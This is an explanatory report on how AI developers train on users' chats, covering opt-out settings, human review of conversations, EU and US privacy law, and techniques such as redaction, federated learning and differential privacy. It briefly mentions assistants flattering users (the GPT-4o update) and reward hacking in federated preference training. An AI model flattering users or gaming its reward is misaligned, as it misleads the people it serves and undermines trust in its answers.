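| Use a temporary chat | Training, history and new memories | Use of existing memories, unless the user turns personalisation off at the start |
| Archive the chat | Nothing that affects learning | Training, if the switch is on |
| Delete the chat | Storage, usually within 30 days | Any saved memory that came from the chat |

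A user who has told ChatGPT about a diabetes diagnosis may turn off memory, notice that ChatGPT no longer mentions it, and wrongly conclude that OpenAI can no longer train on the conversation. Someone who turns off training instead may be surprised when ChatGPT brings up the diagnosis a month later.

A training opt-out may not cover advertising either. Engadget reports that opting out of training in Copilot doesn't stop Microsoft from using chats for advertising or general product improvement. Meta has used conversations with Meta AI to target advertising since December 2025, and users can't opt out of this.

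### Google separates history from training

Until November 2026, one Gemini setting, Keep Activity, controlled both history and training. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), which reports on Google's help pages as of November 8, lists the setting as on by default for adults and does not distinguish between free and paid plans.

With the setting on, Google saved chats for 18 months (or another period the user chose), trained on them and sent some to human reviewers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* said in August 2026 that with the setting off, the company kept new chats for 72 hours and didn't train on them unless the user sent feedback. But the user also lost their chat history and the connection to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes how its writer turned the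 setting off to avoid human review and only then discovered these losses.

Google's *We're updating controls in the Gemini app* announced separate settings for history and training, so users can keep their history and still opt out of training. Google also extended how long it stores chats for users who turn history off, from 72 hours to about two months. It says it uses these chats to respond to the user, process feedback, and protect itself, its users and the public. McNeal (2026) reported the change on November 17 in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, with a worldwide rollout due over the following weeks.

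The change helps people who had put up with training because they needed their old chats. It is worse for people who had turned everything off so that Google would hold as little as possible, because Google now keeps their chats about 20 times as long. A longer record could help Google detect misuse that develops over several weeks, but the announcement includes no evidence that 72 hours was too short.

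McNeal also says that history and training are both off by default under the new settings. If so, Google has moved from opt-out to opt-in. But Google's announcement doesn't mention the default, and McNeal doesn't say what happens to people who already had Keep Activity on. If the new default applies only to new accounts, it would affect far fewer people.

### Anthropic begins training on consumer chats

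Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on conversations from personal Claude accounts only if the user had explicitly opted in. In August 2025 it rewrote its terms and gave Free, Pro and Max users until September 28 to accept or decline. The new terms cover coding sessions as well as chats, and apply to an old conversation if the user resumes it.

Allowing training also lets Anthropic keep the data for up to five years, while a 30-day period still applies to people who decline. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic won't use it for future training. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the conversation disappears from the user's history immediately and from the company's storage systems within 30 days.

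### Ratings, old chats and safety checks

The first of three main gaps in an opt-out is that rating an answer can still send the conversation to the developer. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a rating, and removes the link to the user's ID before using it.

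Google's exception was broader, at least before the November change. If a user with Keep Activity off sent feedback, Google could collect the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Someone who asked about a medical test in the morning and rated a recipe in the evening could have sent Google both conversations. Specially trained staff review this material, and Google can keep it for up to three years.

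Most users rarely rate anything, so few will encounter this exception often. But clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button looks like commenting on one answer, and people who have opted out have particular reason to expect the rest of the conversation to stay private. A short warning beside the button would let them decide whether to rate the answer.

Opting out also doesn't cover past conversations. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new ones, and Engadget warns that the same limit applies to assistants in general. Suppose a user describes a dispute with their employer in March, turns training off in June and deletes the chat in July. A model trained in May may already have learned from the chat, and deleting it doesn't remove any copy that OpenAI has separated from the user's account. Google likewise keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the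 originals.

Safety review continues after a user turns off training. OpenAI lists four reasons why authorised staff and contractors may read a conversation: investigating abuse or a security incident, providing support, handling legal matters, and improving models. Opting out removes only the last reason. Google's reviewers may still read temporary chats for safety reasons, and Business Today reports that Microsoft may still have people review Copilot chats after a user opts out, for example to investigate a suspected breach of its rules.

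It's hard to tell whether Google's safety classifiers, the models that detect dangerous requests, can learn from opted-out chats. Google says these chats don't train its AI models, but it also lists updating the classifiers among the ways it protects people. It also says that its Gemini settings don't control whether it uses chats to create anonymized data for improving its services.

### Project Lily

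In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, sometimes as part of whole conversations, and to rate and criticize ChatGPT's answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked internal documents, real prompts and an interview with someone who worked with the material.

For each prompt, a contractor summarizes what the user wanted and scores four possible answers from 1 to 7, according to Tom's Guide's *Humans may be reading your ChatGPT prompts*. The guidelines penalize flattery, unnecessary emojis and endings meant only to keep the user talking, and they forbid claims of human experience, such as "As a chef, I like to". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that the contractors flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise check the facts. One reviewer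 complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves.

Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI runs conversations through an automated Privacy Filter before contractors see them. But the company acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations. Contractors often also receive a "user memories summary" of the person's earlier chats, which may include their location. A contractor judging a recipe could therefore learn about the user's job from an unrelated conversation, and some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote secret.

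404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, OpenAI didn't answer directly, and after publication it pointed to a page saying that people may review content to "improve model performance". So OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but where few users would have seen it. The person Cox interviewed didn't think users imagined that a contractor was analysing their conversations.

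Other companies also have people review conversations. Anthropic confirmed that people review Claude conversations when the user has left training on, and Google warns Gemini users about its reviewers. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, though those working on personalisation may see some. King and colleagues cite reporters who identified at least one person from Meta chats that contractors had reviewed.

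Human review also helps counter flattery. Users often reward it, as the GPT-4o update showed, so automatic learning from clicks can reinforce it. A contractor with no stake in the conversation can mark it down. OpenAI could ask contractors to write prompts instead of reading real chats, but invented prompts would probably be less like real requests. The privacy problem would be smaller if OpenAI left out memory summaries that reviewers didn't need and told users plainly, beside the training switch, that people may read their chats.

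### Should training be on by default?

King and colleagues argue that developers should train on a person's chats only if that person opts in. They read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and compared them mainly against the principles of California's consumer privacy law. After Anthropic changed its terms, all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default.

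Their main objection is that most people never change a default, especially one that controls something they can't see. Users are also unlikely to understand what they have agreed to. A chat can reveal much more than a search or a form, such as how a person contracted HIV and not only that they have it. Businesses get privacy by default, while ordinary users have to find a setting, if there is one. The information is also scattered, and the researchers needed six documents to establish OpenAI's practices alone.

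They also criticize the name "Improve the model for everyone", which they say uses guilt to discourage people from opting out. In *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings* (Kantrowitz, 2026), King says such wording suggests "you're going to make this thing worse if you don't comply".

The study shows what companies tell users but can't show which chats they train on. Where a policy said only that a company "may" train on something, the researchers generally assumed that it did. They didn't measure how many people opt out, and based their claim that few would on earlier research about defaults.

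The companies say that training on real conversations makes assistants better. OpenAI says it improves accuracy, general capabilities and safety. Microsoft argues that more varied conversations help Copilot understand regional languages and cultural references. Google justifies the training under European and British law partly by its own and its users' legitimate interest in better services. Those laws give people a right to object.

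These are good reasons to want the data, but they don't show that training has to be on by default. The best argument for that default is selection bias. If only 5% of users opted in, just 500 of a language's 10,000 users would contribute conversations, and they might not be typical of the rest. Variety among users helped in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

Yet the more varied group in those experiments had only 1,268 people, about one in 700,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, and all of them had agreed to share their chats. Anthropic also built several generations of Claude while training on consumer chats only with explicit permission. This suggests that a developer can build a good assistant with opt-in data, but it doesn't show how much better the assistant would be with everyone's chats. A company could find out by training two versions of a model, one on chats from people who had actively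 agreed and one on the larger set, and comparing them separately for each language and group of users.

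## What privacy law requires

In the European Union, whether a developer may train on users' chats by default depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person. Chats contain a lot of this information about users, and often about their relatives and colleagues too. The GDPR doesn't forbid training on it, but the developer needs a legal basis and has to respect users' rights afterwards.

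### Consent or legitimate interests

Of the GDPR's six legal bases, the two that matter most for training on chats are consent and legitimate interests.

Consent has to be a free, specific and informed choice that the user makes through an action, such as ticking an empty box. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019, in a case about cookies, that a box ticked in advance doesn't count. A training switch that is already on when someone opens an account therefore isn't consent, and a developer who trains by default needs another legal basis. Users can withdraw consent at any time without giving a reason, but withdrawing it doesn't make earlier training unlawful.

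A company that relies on legitimate interests can use personal data without asking for consent if it passes a three-part test. Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which is made up of Europe's privacy regulators, explains how the test applies to AI models.

The company has to name an interest that is lawful, real and specific. The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational assistant can qualify. A general wish to improve products isn't enough, according to *GDPR, l'UE apre all'AI senza consenso*, an article on the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it.

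The training must also be necessary for that interest. Regulators look at how much personal data the developer uses and whether it could reach the same goal less intrusively. If an assistant trained only on volunteers' chats were about as good as one trained on everyone's, it would be hard to argue that the developer needed the other chats. A developer that compared the two would therefore have evidence about legal necessity as well as performance.

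Finally, the company weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. The result depends largely on what those people could reasonably expect and what harm the training could do. Safeguards help the company's case. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, the EDPB's examples include pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes) and an unconditional opt-out from the outset. An opt-out hidden in a menu should count for less, because people who don't know about the training can't expect it or refuse it.

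### Old chats and sensitive subjects

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company must state why it collects data and can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. A user might give an AI assistant personal details to get help with a letter to their landlord. If the developer clearly said at the time that it would also train on chats, training was one of the original purposes. If the developer decides two years later to train on those chats, it must either get the user's consent or assess whether training is compatible with the original purpose. That assessment considers how closely the two purposes are related, how sensitive the chats are and how training could affect the user.

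Information about health, religion, sexuality or political opinions has stronger protection. To use it, a company with a legitimate interest also needs an exception, such as the person's explicit consent or the fact that they have clearly made the information public. Typing it into a private chat doesn't count as making it public.

In a 2023 ruling in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rules apply to the whole set. Taken literally, this is a serious problem for training on chats, since any large collection will include someone's medical diagnosis.

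### What a user has to show

When a company relies on legitimate interests to use personal data, users can object under Article 21 of the GDPR by giving reasons related to their own situation. A general dislike of AI may not be enough, but "these chats describe my treatment for depression, and my colleagues could recognise me" should be. The user doesn't have to prove harm. The company must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the user's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. If the objection is to direct marketing, the company must always accept it.

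While the company considers the objection, the user can require it to restrict the data, which means it may store the chat but not train on it. The company normally has one month to answer, plus two more if the request is complex.

Users also have a right to erasure if they successfully object to the use of their data, if they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for using it, or if they show that the company used it unlawfully. This right has exceptions, for example when another law requires the company to keep a record.

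A dispute about a baptism register may help settle what counts as erasure. A former Catholic wanted his details removed from the register in Ghent, but the diocese only crossed them out, leaving them readable. *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, reports an October 1 opinion by Advocate General Laila Medina, an adviser to the Court of Justice. Her opinion, which doesn't bind that court, is that someone who objects may seek erasure, and that if the national court grants it, the Church must make the identifying details unreadable.

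The training opt-out switches in ChatGPT and similar products are easier to use than the right to object because users don't have to give a reason. But ChatGPT's switch applies only to new chats, while a request for erasure can also cover old ones.

### When the model itself is personal data

Erasing a stored chat is straightforward, but erasure from a model depends on whether the weights still contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, because it contains only numerical relationships between tokens. The EDPB's opinion later that year requires regulators to decide case by case.

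Under the EDPB's opinion, a model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that the model's answers reveal such data, whether or not the person asking was looking for it. Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain this data. The developer should be able to show them its test results and the steps it took to limit the risks. The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", so two regulators could disagree about the same results.

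The EDPB also considers what happens if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully.

- **The developer runs the model itself, and the model still contains personal data.** Regulators decide in each case whether the unlawful training also makes it unlawful to run the model.
- **Another company runs a model that still contains personal data.** That company should have made reasonable checks before using it, such as whether a court or regulator had found that the developer broke the law.
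- **The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it.** The GDPR then doesn't apply to running the model, as long as nobody uses it to process new personal data. If somebody does, the unlawful training doesn't by itself make that new processing unlawful.

In all three cases, regulators can still fine the developer for the unlawful training, order it to delete some or all of the training data, or order it to delete the model if that is proportionate. When a developer updates one model from another, each new checkpoint may also retain what the earlier one learned from unlawful data.

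### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changing the GDPR to settle some of these arguments. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules. The amendments to the EU AI Act took effect in July 2026, but those to the GDPR are not yet law.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The European Parliament, where noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments, expects to adopt its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Negotiations on a final text can't start until it does, so the current GDPR still applies in full.

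Governments also changed their minds during the year. In April, they opposed the Commission's article on AI training (Agence Europe, 2026), although the EDPB had supported the idea if it came with safeguards. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that legitimate interests were back in the draft by May 21.

A new Article 88 bis in the Council's text would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. ilsoftware.it reports that developing AI would not count as a legitimate interest in itself, so companies would still have to pass the three-part test. The biggest difference from the Commission's proposal is that the Council refers to the existing right to object, for which users need reasons, whereas the Commission wanted an unconditional right to object to AI training.

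The text adds an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training data incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. As Cornelißen describes it, the exception doesn't cover sensitive data that a company collects on purpose, so it probably wouldn't help a developer who set out to gather medical corrections.

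Under another change, pseudonymised data would no longer count as personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind the codes. But firms that process data on a developer's behalf, presumably including contractors hired to review chats, would still be subject to the GDPR.

The Commission's main argument is cost. It expects the whole package to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Supporters also want more legal certainty, since many developers already rely on legitimate interests without knowing whether a court will agree. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* welcomes the Commission's proposals as clarifications rather than a fundamental change of policy.

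In *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”*, the privacy group noyb argues that the Council's version would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it involved AI, including the use of decades-old chats and posts and of data about people who were never customers. It says the safeguards only repeat existing duties, and that the largest American companies would gain most because they hold the most data. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports another objection, that the GDPR normally permits data use for a particular purpose, whereas the proposed article would permit it for a particular technology.

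European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups that includes noyb, questions whether the change is needed. Its policy adviser, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, says in the Clubic interview *EDRi : « On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles »* that the Commission never showed that the problems come from the law rather than from weak enforcement.

noyb seems to exaggerate how automatic the permission would be, because the three-part test remains. It is on firmer ground about the safeguards. Cornelißen notes that the right to object would apply whatever legal basis a company used, which is a modest addition, but users would lose the unconditional objection that the Commission had offered them. That matters a lot for chats, since an unconditional right would turn today's voluntary opt-outs into a legal duty.

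### Decisions in Italy and Germany

Courts have settled less than news coverage suggests. Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, after a fault exposed some users' data. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found, among other things, that OpenAI hadn't shown it had identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data.

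On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a civil court in Rome, annulled the whole decision. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country normally answers to that country's regulator for activities across the EU. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, a few weeks after Italy opened formal proceedings. The court held that Italy should then have handed the case over to Ireland. The Italian authority had sent Ireland only the parts about continuing violations, arguing that it could still punish violations that had ended earlier. The court found no legal basis for this distinction.

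The judge therefore never considered whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the result as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". The authority can appeal only to Italy's Court of Cassation, on points of law, and it is unclear whether it has done so. Under the ruling, a company can move a case to another regulator by opening an EU office before the first regulator reaches a final decision.

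In 2025, a German court considered whether Meta had a legal basis for training its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, though only in emergency proceedings. A consumer group from North Rhine-Westphalia had asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. On May 23, the court refused, after finding that Meta could probably rely on legitimate interests. It took into account that Meta would use public posts and remove some direct identifiers, and that it had told users about its plans and let them object or make their posts private.

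The court held that users had made their own sensitive data public by posting it. It also held that when a post revealed sensitive data about someone else, such as a friend's illness, the ban on processing such data would apply only once that person asked Meta to remove it. The court borrowed the second rule from a Court of Justice ruling on search engines, and other courts may not extend it to AI training.

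The judgment is final for the emergency proceedings, but a full trial could still follow, and the Court of Justice could still rule differently. It is also weak support for training on private chats, because the court's reasoning depended heavily on the posts being public.

### Quiet changes and deleted models in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead brings privacy cases under its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC has no general rule against training on chats, so a case usually depends on what the company told its users.

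In February 2024, FTC staff warned that an AI company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it promised to use data for one purpose, then starts training on that data and announces this only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its privacy policy. The warning followed earlier cases and was not a new rule. In 2004 the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its policy and rented out information it had already collected.

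In 2025, Anthropic asked existing users to accept or decline its new terms, which was much more open than changing only a paragraph on its website. A company that made only the website change would be at greater risk, especially if it also trained on old chats.

The FTC can also require a company to delete models it built with improperly obtained data. Everalbum told users of its photo app, Ever, that it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most users, who couldn't turn it off. The company also kept photos from deactivated accounts. In 2021, it agreed to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had built with users' pictures. A year later, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

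A 2023 case against Amazon involved something closer to learning from conversations. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings from Alexa indefinitely, and sometimes kept the transcripts after parents asked it to delete them. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain recordings and stop using them to train its algorithms.

These cases ended in settlements, so they don't show how a court would rule if a company fought such an order. They also involved fairly narrow products. Deleting the model behind a general assistant would affect hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the violation, so a court might well prefer a smaller remedy.

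### One medical correction

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks an assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with the lithium she takes for bipolar disorder. It says yes. She replies that her psychiatrist warned her that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels dangerously. The assistant saves "takes lithium" in its memory, and the developer uses her correction to train the next checkpoint, relying on legitimate interests as its legal basis. A year later, she objects and asks the developer to erase her data, explaining that her employer doesn't know about her illness.

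Her reason clearly relates to her own situation, and the developer would struggle to show compelling grounds for refusing, because one correction barely changes a model and a pharmacist could write the same lesson without using her chat. Even if that argument fails, she may have a separate ground for erasure. The chat contains health data, so the training was unlawful from the start if the developer had neither her explicit consent nor another exception.

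| Where the correction is | What the developer must do | What may remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Future training | Stop using her chat | Very little |
| Stored chat and memory | Delete both | Whether it needs a copy for a legal claim or duty |
| Training examples and reviewers' notes | Delete whatever can still be linked to her | Whether removing her name made them anonymous |
| Checkpoint already trained | Assess whether it can reveal her details | Whether it has to change, retrain or withdraw the model |
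| The fact that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels | Nothing, because this isn't personal data | Nothing |

The third row matters because a developer may claim that it can't find her examples after separating them from her account. Removing her user ID doesn't make the text anonymous if it still mentions her town, job and diagnosis, because somebody who knows her could recognise her.

The checkpoint is the hardest part. If it has learned only the general fact about ibuprofen, she has no claim to have that removed, and removing it could endanger other patients. If a prompt can make it reveal her illness, it contains her personal data and her right to erasure should apply. The developer might offer a filter that blocks her name, which would stop the assistant from showing her details but leave them in the weights, much as the Ghent man's details remained readable under the line through his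 name.

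## Techniques that limit what training reveals about users

Keeping a model from learning private details is easier than removing them afterwards. The woman in Lyon would have much less to erase if the model had never learned that she takes lithium. Developers can reduce the chance that a model learns such details by removing identifying information from chats before training, leaving the chats on users' own devices, or adding random noise so that no single person changes the model much.

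OpenAI says it removes identifying details from its training data where possible. Google has trained models for its phone keyboard on users' devices, with noise added during training. Applying either on-device training or added noise to an assistant's preference training is still mostly a research topic, and so is reliably removing the effect of one person's data from a large model.

### What a trained model can give away

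A model may memorise training text and repeat it to other users. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested how much this depends on the training method. They used Python programs written by another model. Some contained invented file paths with a person's name and project, to stand in for private data. After training, they gave the model the beginning of each program and checked whether it continued with a near-copy of the original. They didn't count a match if a control model that had never seen the program also produced it.

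| Training method | Ordinary code memorised | Private-looking file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning directly on the programs | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning (IPO, a relative of DPO) | 18.2–19.5% | 0.6% |

A reward model passes on only a score for each answer, so little of the text can reach the assistant, whereas IPO trains the assistant on the text itself. Pappu and colleagues conclude that a reward model is the safer choice for sensitive preferences. However, the IPO tests used different base models, and the models reproduced hardly any file paths, so it is uncertain how much safer a reward model is. Searching for near-copies also misses secrets that a model reveals in other words.

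Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove what a model has memorised. In one paper, a model memorised 319 pieces of code during fine-tuning, and 43–47% of them remained memorised after reinforcement learning (the abstract calls this a majority). The fine-tuned model reproduced private-looking file paths in 54.8% of its completions. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty left that rate unchanged, while a weak penalty let it fall to 12.6%. The KL penalty, which is used to stop an assistant from drifting too far during training, can therefore also preserve what it has memorised.

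A user's choice between two answers can be private even if the prompt and answers are public. For example, a choice between two answers about abortion may reveal the user's politics. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who knows the prompt and both answers and uses the model to guess which one the person chose. Across three datasets, DPO improved the attacker's guesses by 7.4 to 9.8 percentage points more on pairs from the training data than on unseen pairs.

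An attacker may also try to find out whether a person's rating was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If the ratings came from an addiction service, confirming that someone's rating was included would reveal that they had used the service. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) argues that DPO is more vulnerable to membership inference than PPO because DPO tends to overfit the preference data.

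Reward models can learn about the raters too. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of the data. It predicted most held-out choices correctly, so strong memorisation was rare. But in the Community Alignment dataset, it did much worse on unseen choices from people with at most a secondary education. The researchers conclude that it had memorised something about this group, most of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Users normally can't query a reward model directly, which makes such leaks harder to exploit.

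### Redaction and its error rates

Redaction software finds identifying details and replaces them with labels such as "[PERSON]". The simplest kind searches for patterns, such as the format of a phone number. It finds most email addresses but can't distinguish a colleague named Jordan from the country.

OpenAI (2026) released a downloadable version of Privacy Filter, the software it runs on chats before contractors read them. The model checks the words on both sides of a possible identifier and sorts the identifiers it finds into eight categories: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version in its own work.

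On a benchmark of artificial text, Privacy Filter found 98% of the identifying details. It was right about 94% of the passages it flagged, or 97% after OpenAI fixed errors in the benchmark. But if a chat contains ten identifying details and misses are independent, there is an 18% chance that the filter will miss at least one.

The filter can do much worse on unfamiliar text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of details found with the share of flags that are correct, was 54% in one specialised field before fine-tuning and 96% afterwards. OpenAI warns that the filter may miss uncommon names and may do less well in languages other than English, so it may give the least protection to people whose names were rare in its training data.

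*PRvL* (2025) gives examples of both kinds of error. Given "Here's what Jordan emailed on the 22nd", one model masked the date and left the name. Another masked the restaurant name "Quantum Bistro", which didn't identify anybody.

Masking too much can also make feedback useless for training. If a user complains that an email to Marta calls her Maria, and the software replaces both names with "[PERSON]", the complaint no longer makes sense. Numbered labels, such as "[PERSON 1]" and "[PERSON 2]", would preserve its meaning. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) uses consistent labels in all four designs it compares, and measures both how many personal details each design finds and how many useful business terms it keeps.

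Context can identify a person even when Privacy Filter makes no mistakes. None of its categories covers jobs or illnesses, and OpenAI designed it to keep context that isn't strongly linked to a person. Suppose a chat shows that the user is a veterinarian with bipolar disorder in a town of 20,000. If one resident in 100 has the condition and one in 500 is a veterinarian, only 0.4 residents would fit both on average, so the user is probably the only one. Even if the filter masks the town's name, a mention of its annual cheese festival may reveal which town it is.

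*RedactionBench* (2026) builds its test around the problem that the same detail can be harmless in one document and identifying in another. A high score on a list of names and numbers therefore doesn't show how many people remain identifiable. OpenAI says Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool. According to Tom's Guide, internal documents show that sensitive personal details routinely get past the company's safeguards to reviewers.

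### Federated learning on users' devices

With federated learning, the user's text stays on their device, which trains a copy of the model and sends back only the resulting changes. The best-known deployed example is Google's keyboard, Gboard. Google announced in 2017 that it was testing the method there, and later used it to train the model that suggests the next word.

1. Google's server sends the current model to a sample of phones that are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi.
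2. Each phone trains the model briefly on text its user has typed.
3. The phone sends back the change in the model's weights.
4. The server averages the changes, updates the model and starts another round with other phones.

If phone $k$ has $n_k$ examples out of $n$ in total and proposes the change $\Delta_k$, the new weights are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k.$$

In 2018, Google researchers reported that a model trained on users' phones predicted the next word better than one trained on a server. The phones held real typing, which was better data for the task.

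A change in weights can still reveal the text that produced it. If a phone's change makes the model much more likely to predict an unusual surname, the phone's user has probably typed that surname. Secure aggregation hides individual changes by letting the server see only their sum. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its change and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the sum.

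For example, suppose phones A, B and C compute changes of 3, 5 and −2 to a weight. A and B share the number 10, A and C share 7, and B and C share 4. A sends 3 + 10 + 7 = 20, B sends 5 − 10 + 4 = −1, and C sends −2 − 7 − 4 = −13. The sum is 6, the same as 3 + 5 − 2, but no single message reveals a phone's own change. Real systems also have to handle phones that lose their connection halfway through.

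Secure aggregation makes poisoning harder to detect, because a developer who sees only the sum of users' contributions can't inspect a suspicious one. The sum can also reveal a rare phrase if only one phone could have supplied it.

Even small assistants have billions of weights, which makes them harder to train on phones than Gboard's early next-word model, which had about 1.4 million. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) avoids training the assistant on phones. Each device uses its user's preferences to train a selector, a model that predicts which of two answers is better. The server combines the selectors, uses the result to label new pairs of answers, and trains the assistant on those pairs with a method such as DPO.

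Because the devices' users want different things, the combined selector mostly captures what many of them have in common. The paper also identifies reward hacking as a problem. Small models like those Kongsilp trained every night could in principle learn entirely on one device, but then they wouldn't benefit from other users' corrections.

### What epsilon and delta mean

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a computation with some randomness in it. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible results $O$,

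$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

The same must hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits how much more likely one record can make any result. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, the limit is a factor of 2.72. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that your record is in the data, seeing the trained model can raise that to at most 73%. With $\varepsilon = 16$, the factor is almost nine million, so the formal limit guarantees almost no protection, although a real attack may reveal much less than the limit allows.

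Delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance for cases where the first limit fails. It should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. With 100,000 records and a $\delta$ of 1 in 100,000, a program could publish one random person's record in full and still satisfy the definition.

A model trained with differential privacy can still learn general facts. It could learn from many users that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, while revealing very little about whether the woman in Lyon was among them.

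### Randomised thumbs ratings

With randomised response, the user's device adds the noise before the developer sees a rating. It reports the true thumb with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and the opposite thumb otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $p$ is 0.731. A reported thumbs-up is then 2.72 times as likely from somebody who liked the answer as from somebody who didn't, which is exactly what the definition permits. Anyone whose thumbs-down comes to light can plausibly say that the device flipped it.

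The developer can still estimate overall approval. If $a$ is the true share of thumbs-up and $q$ the reported share, then $q = pa + (1-p)(1-a)$. Suppose 55% of the reports are positive. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{q - (1-p)}{2p - 1} = \frac{0.55 - 0.269}{0.462} \approx 0.61,$$

so about 61% of the users approved.

The estimate is less precise than one from honest reports. With 1,000 users, the 95% margin of error is about 6.7 percentage points, compared with 3.0 without the noise. The developer needs almost five times as many ratings for the same precision, but users rate very few answers. With 100 ratings, the margin is about 21 points, too wide to show whether most people approved.

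Correcting a percentage for flipped ratings is easy, but training on the individual reports is harder. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the device flips about 27% of the ratings. The developer can't tell which ones, and an ordinary training method treats them all as true.

### Private training step by step

To protect the whole conversation, the developer can add noise during training instead. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD).

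1. The software takes a batch of $m$ examples and calculates a gradient $g_i$ for each, which shows how the example would change the weights.
2. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise and divides by the batch size.
4. It updates the weights, adds the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stops when the total reaches the chosen limit.

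The second and third steps give

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + z\right),$$

where $z$ is noise whose size is proportional to $C$. With $C = 1$, an unusual message with a gradient of length 5 counts for a fifth of its original strength, while one of length 0.8 is unchanged. Since no message can contribute more than length 1, the developer knows how much noise it takes to hide any of them.

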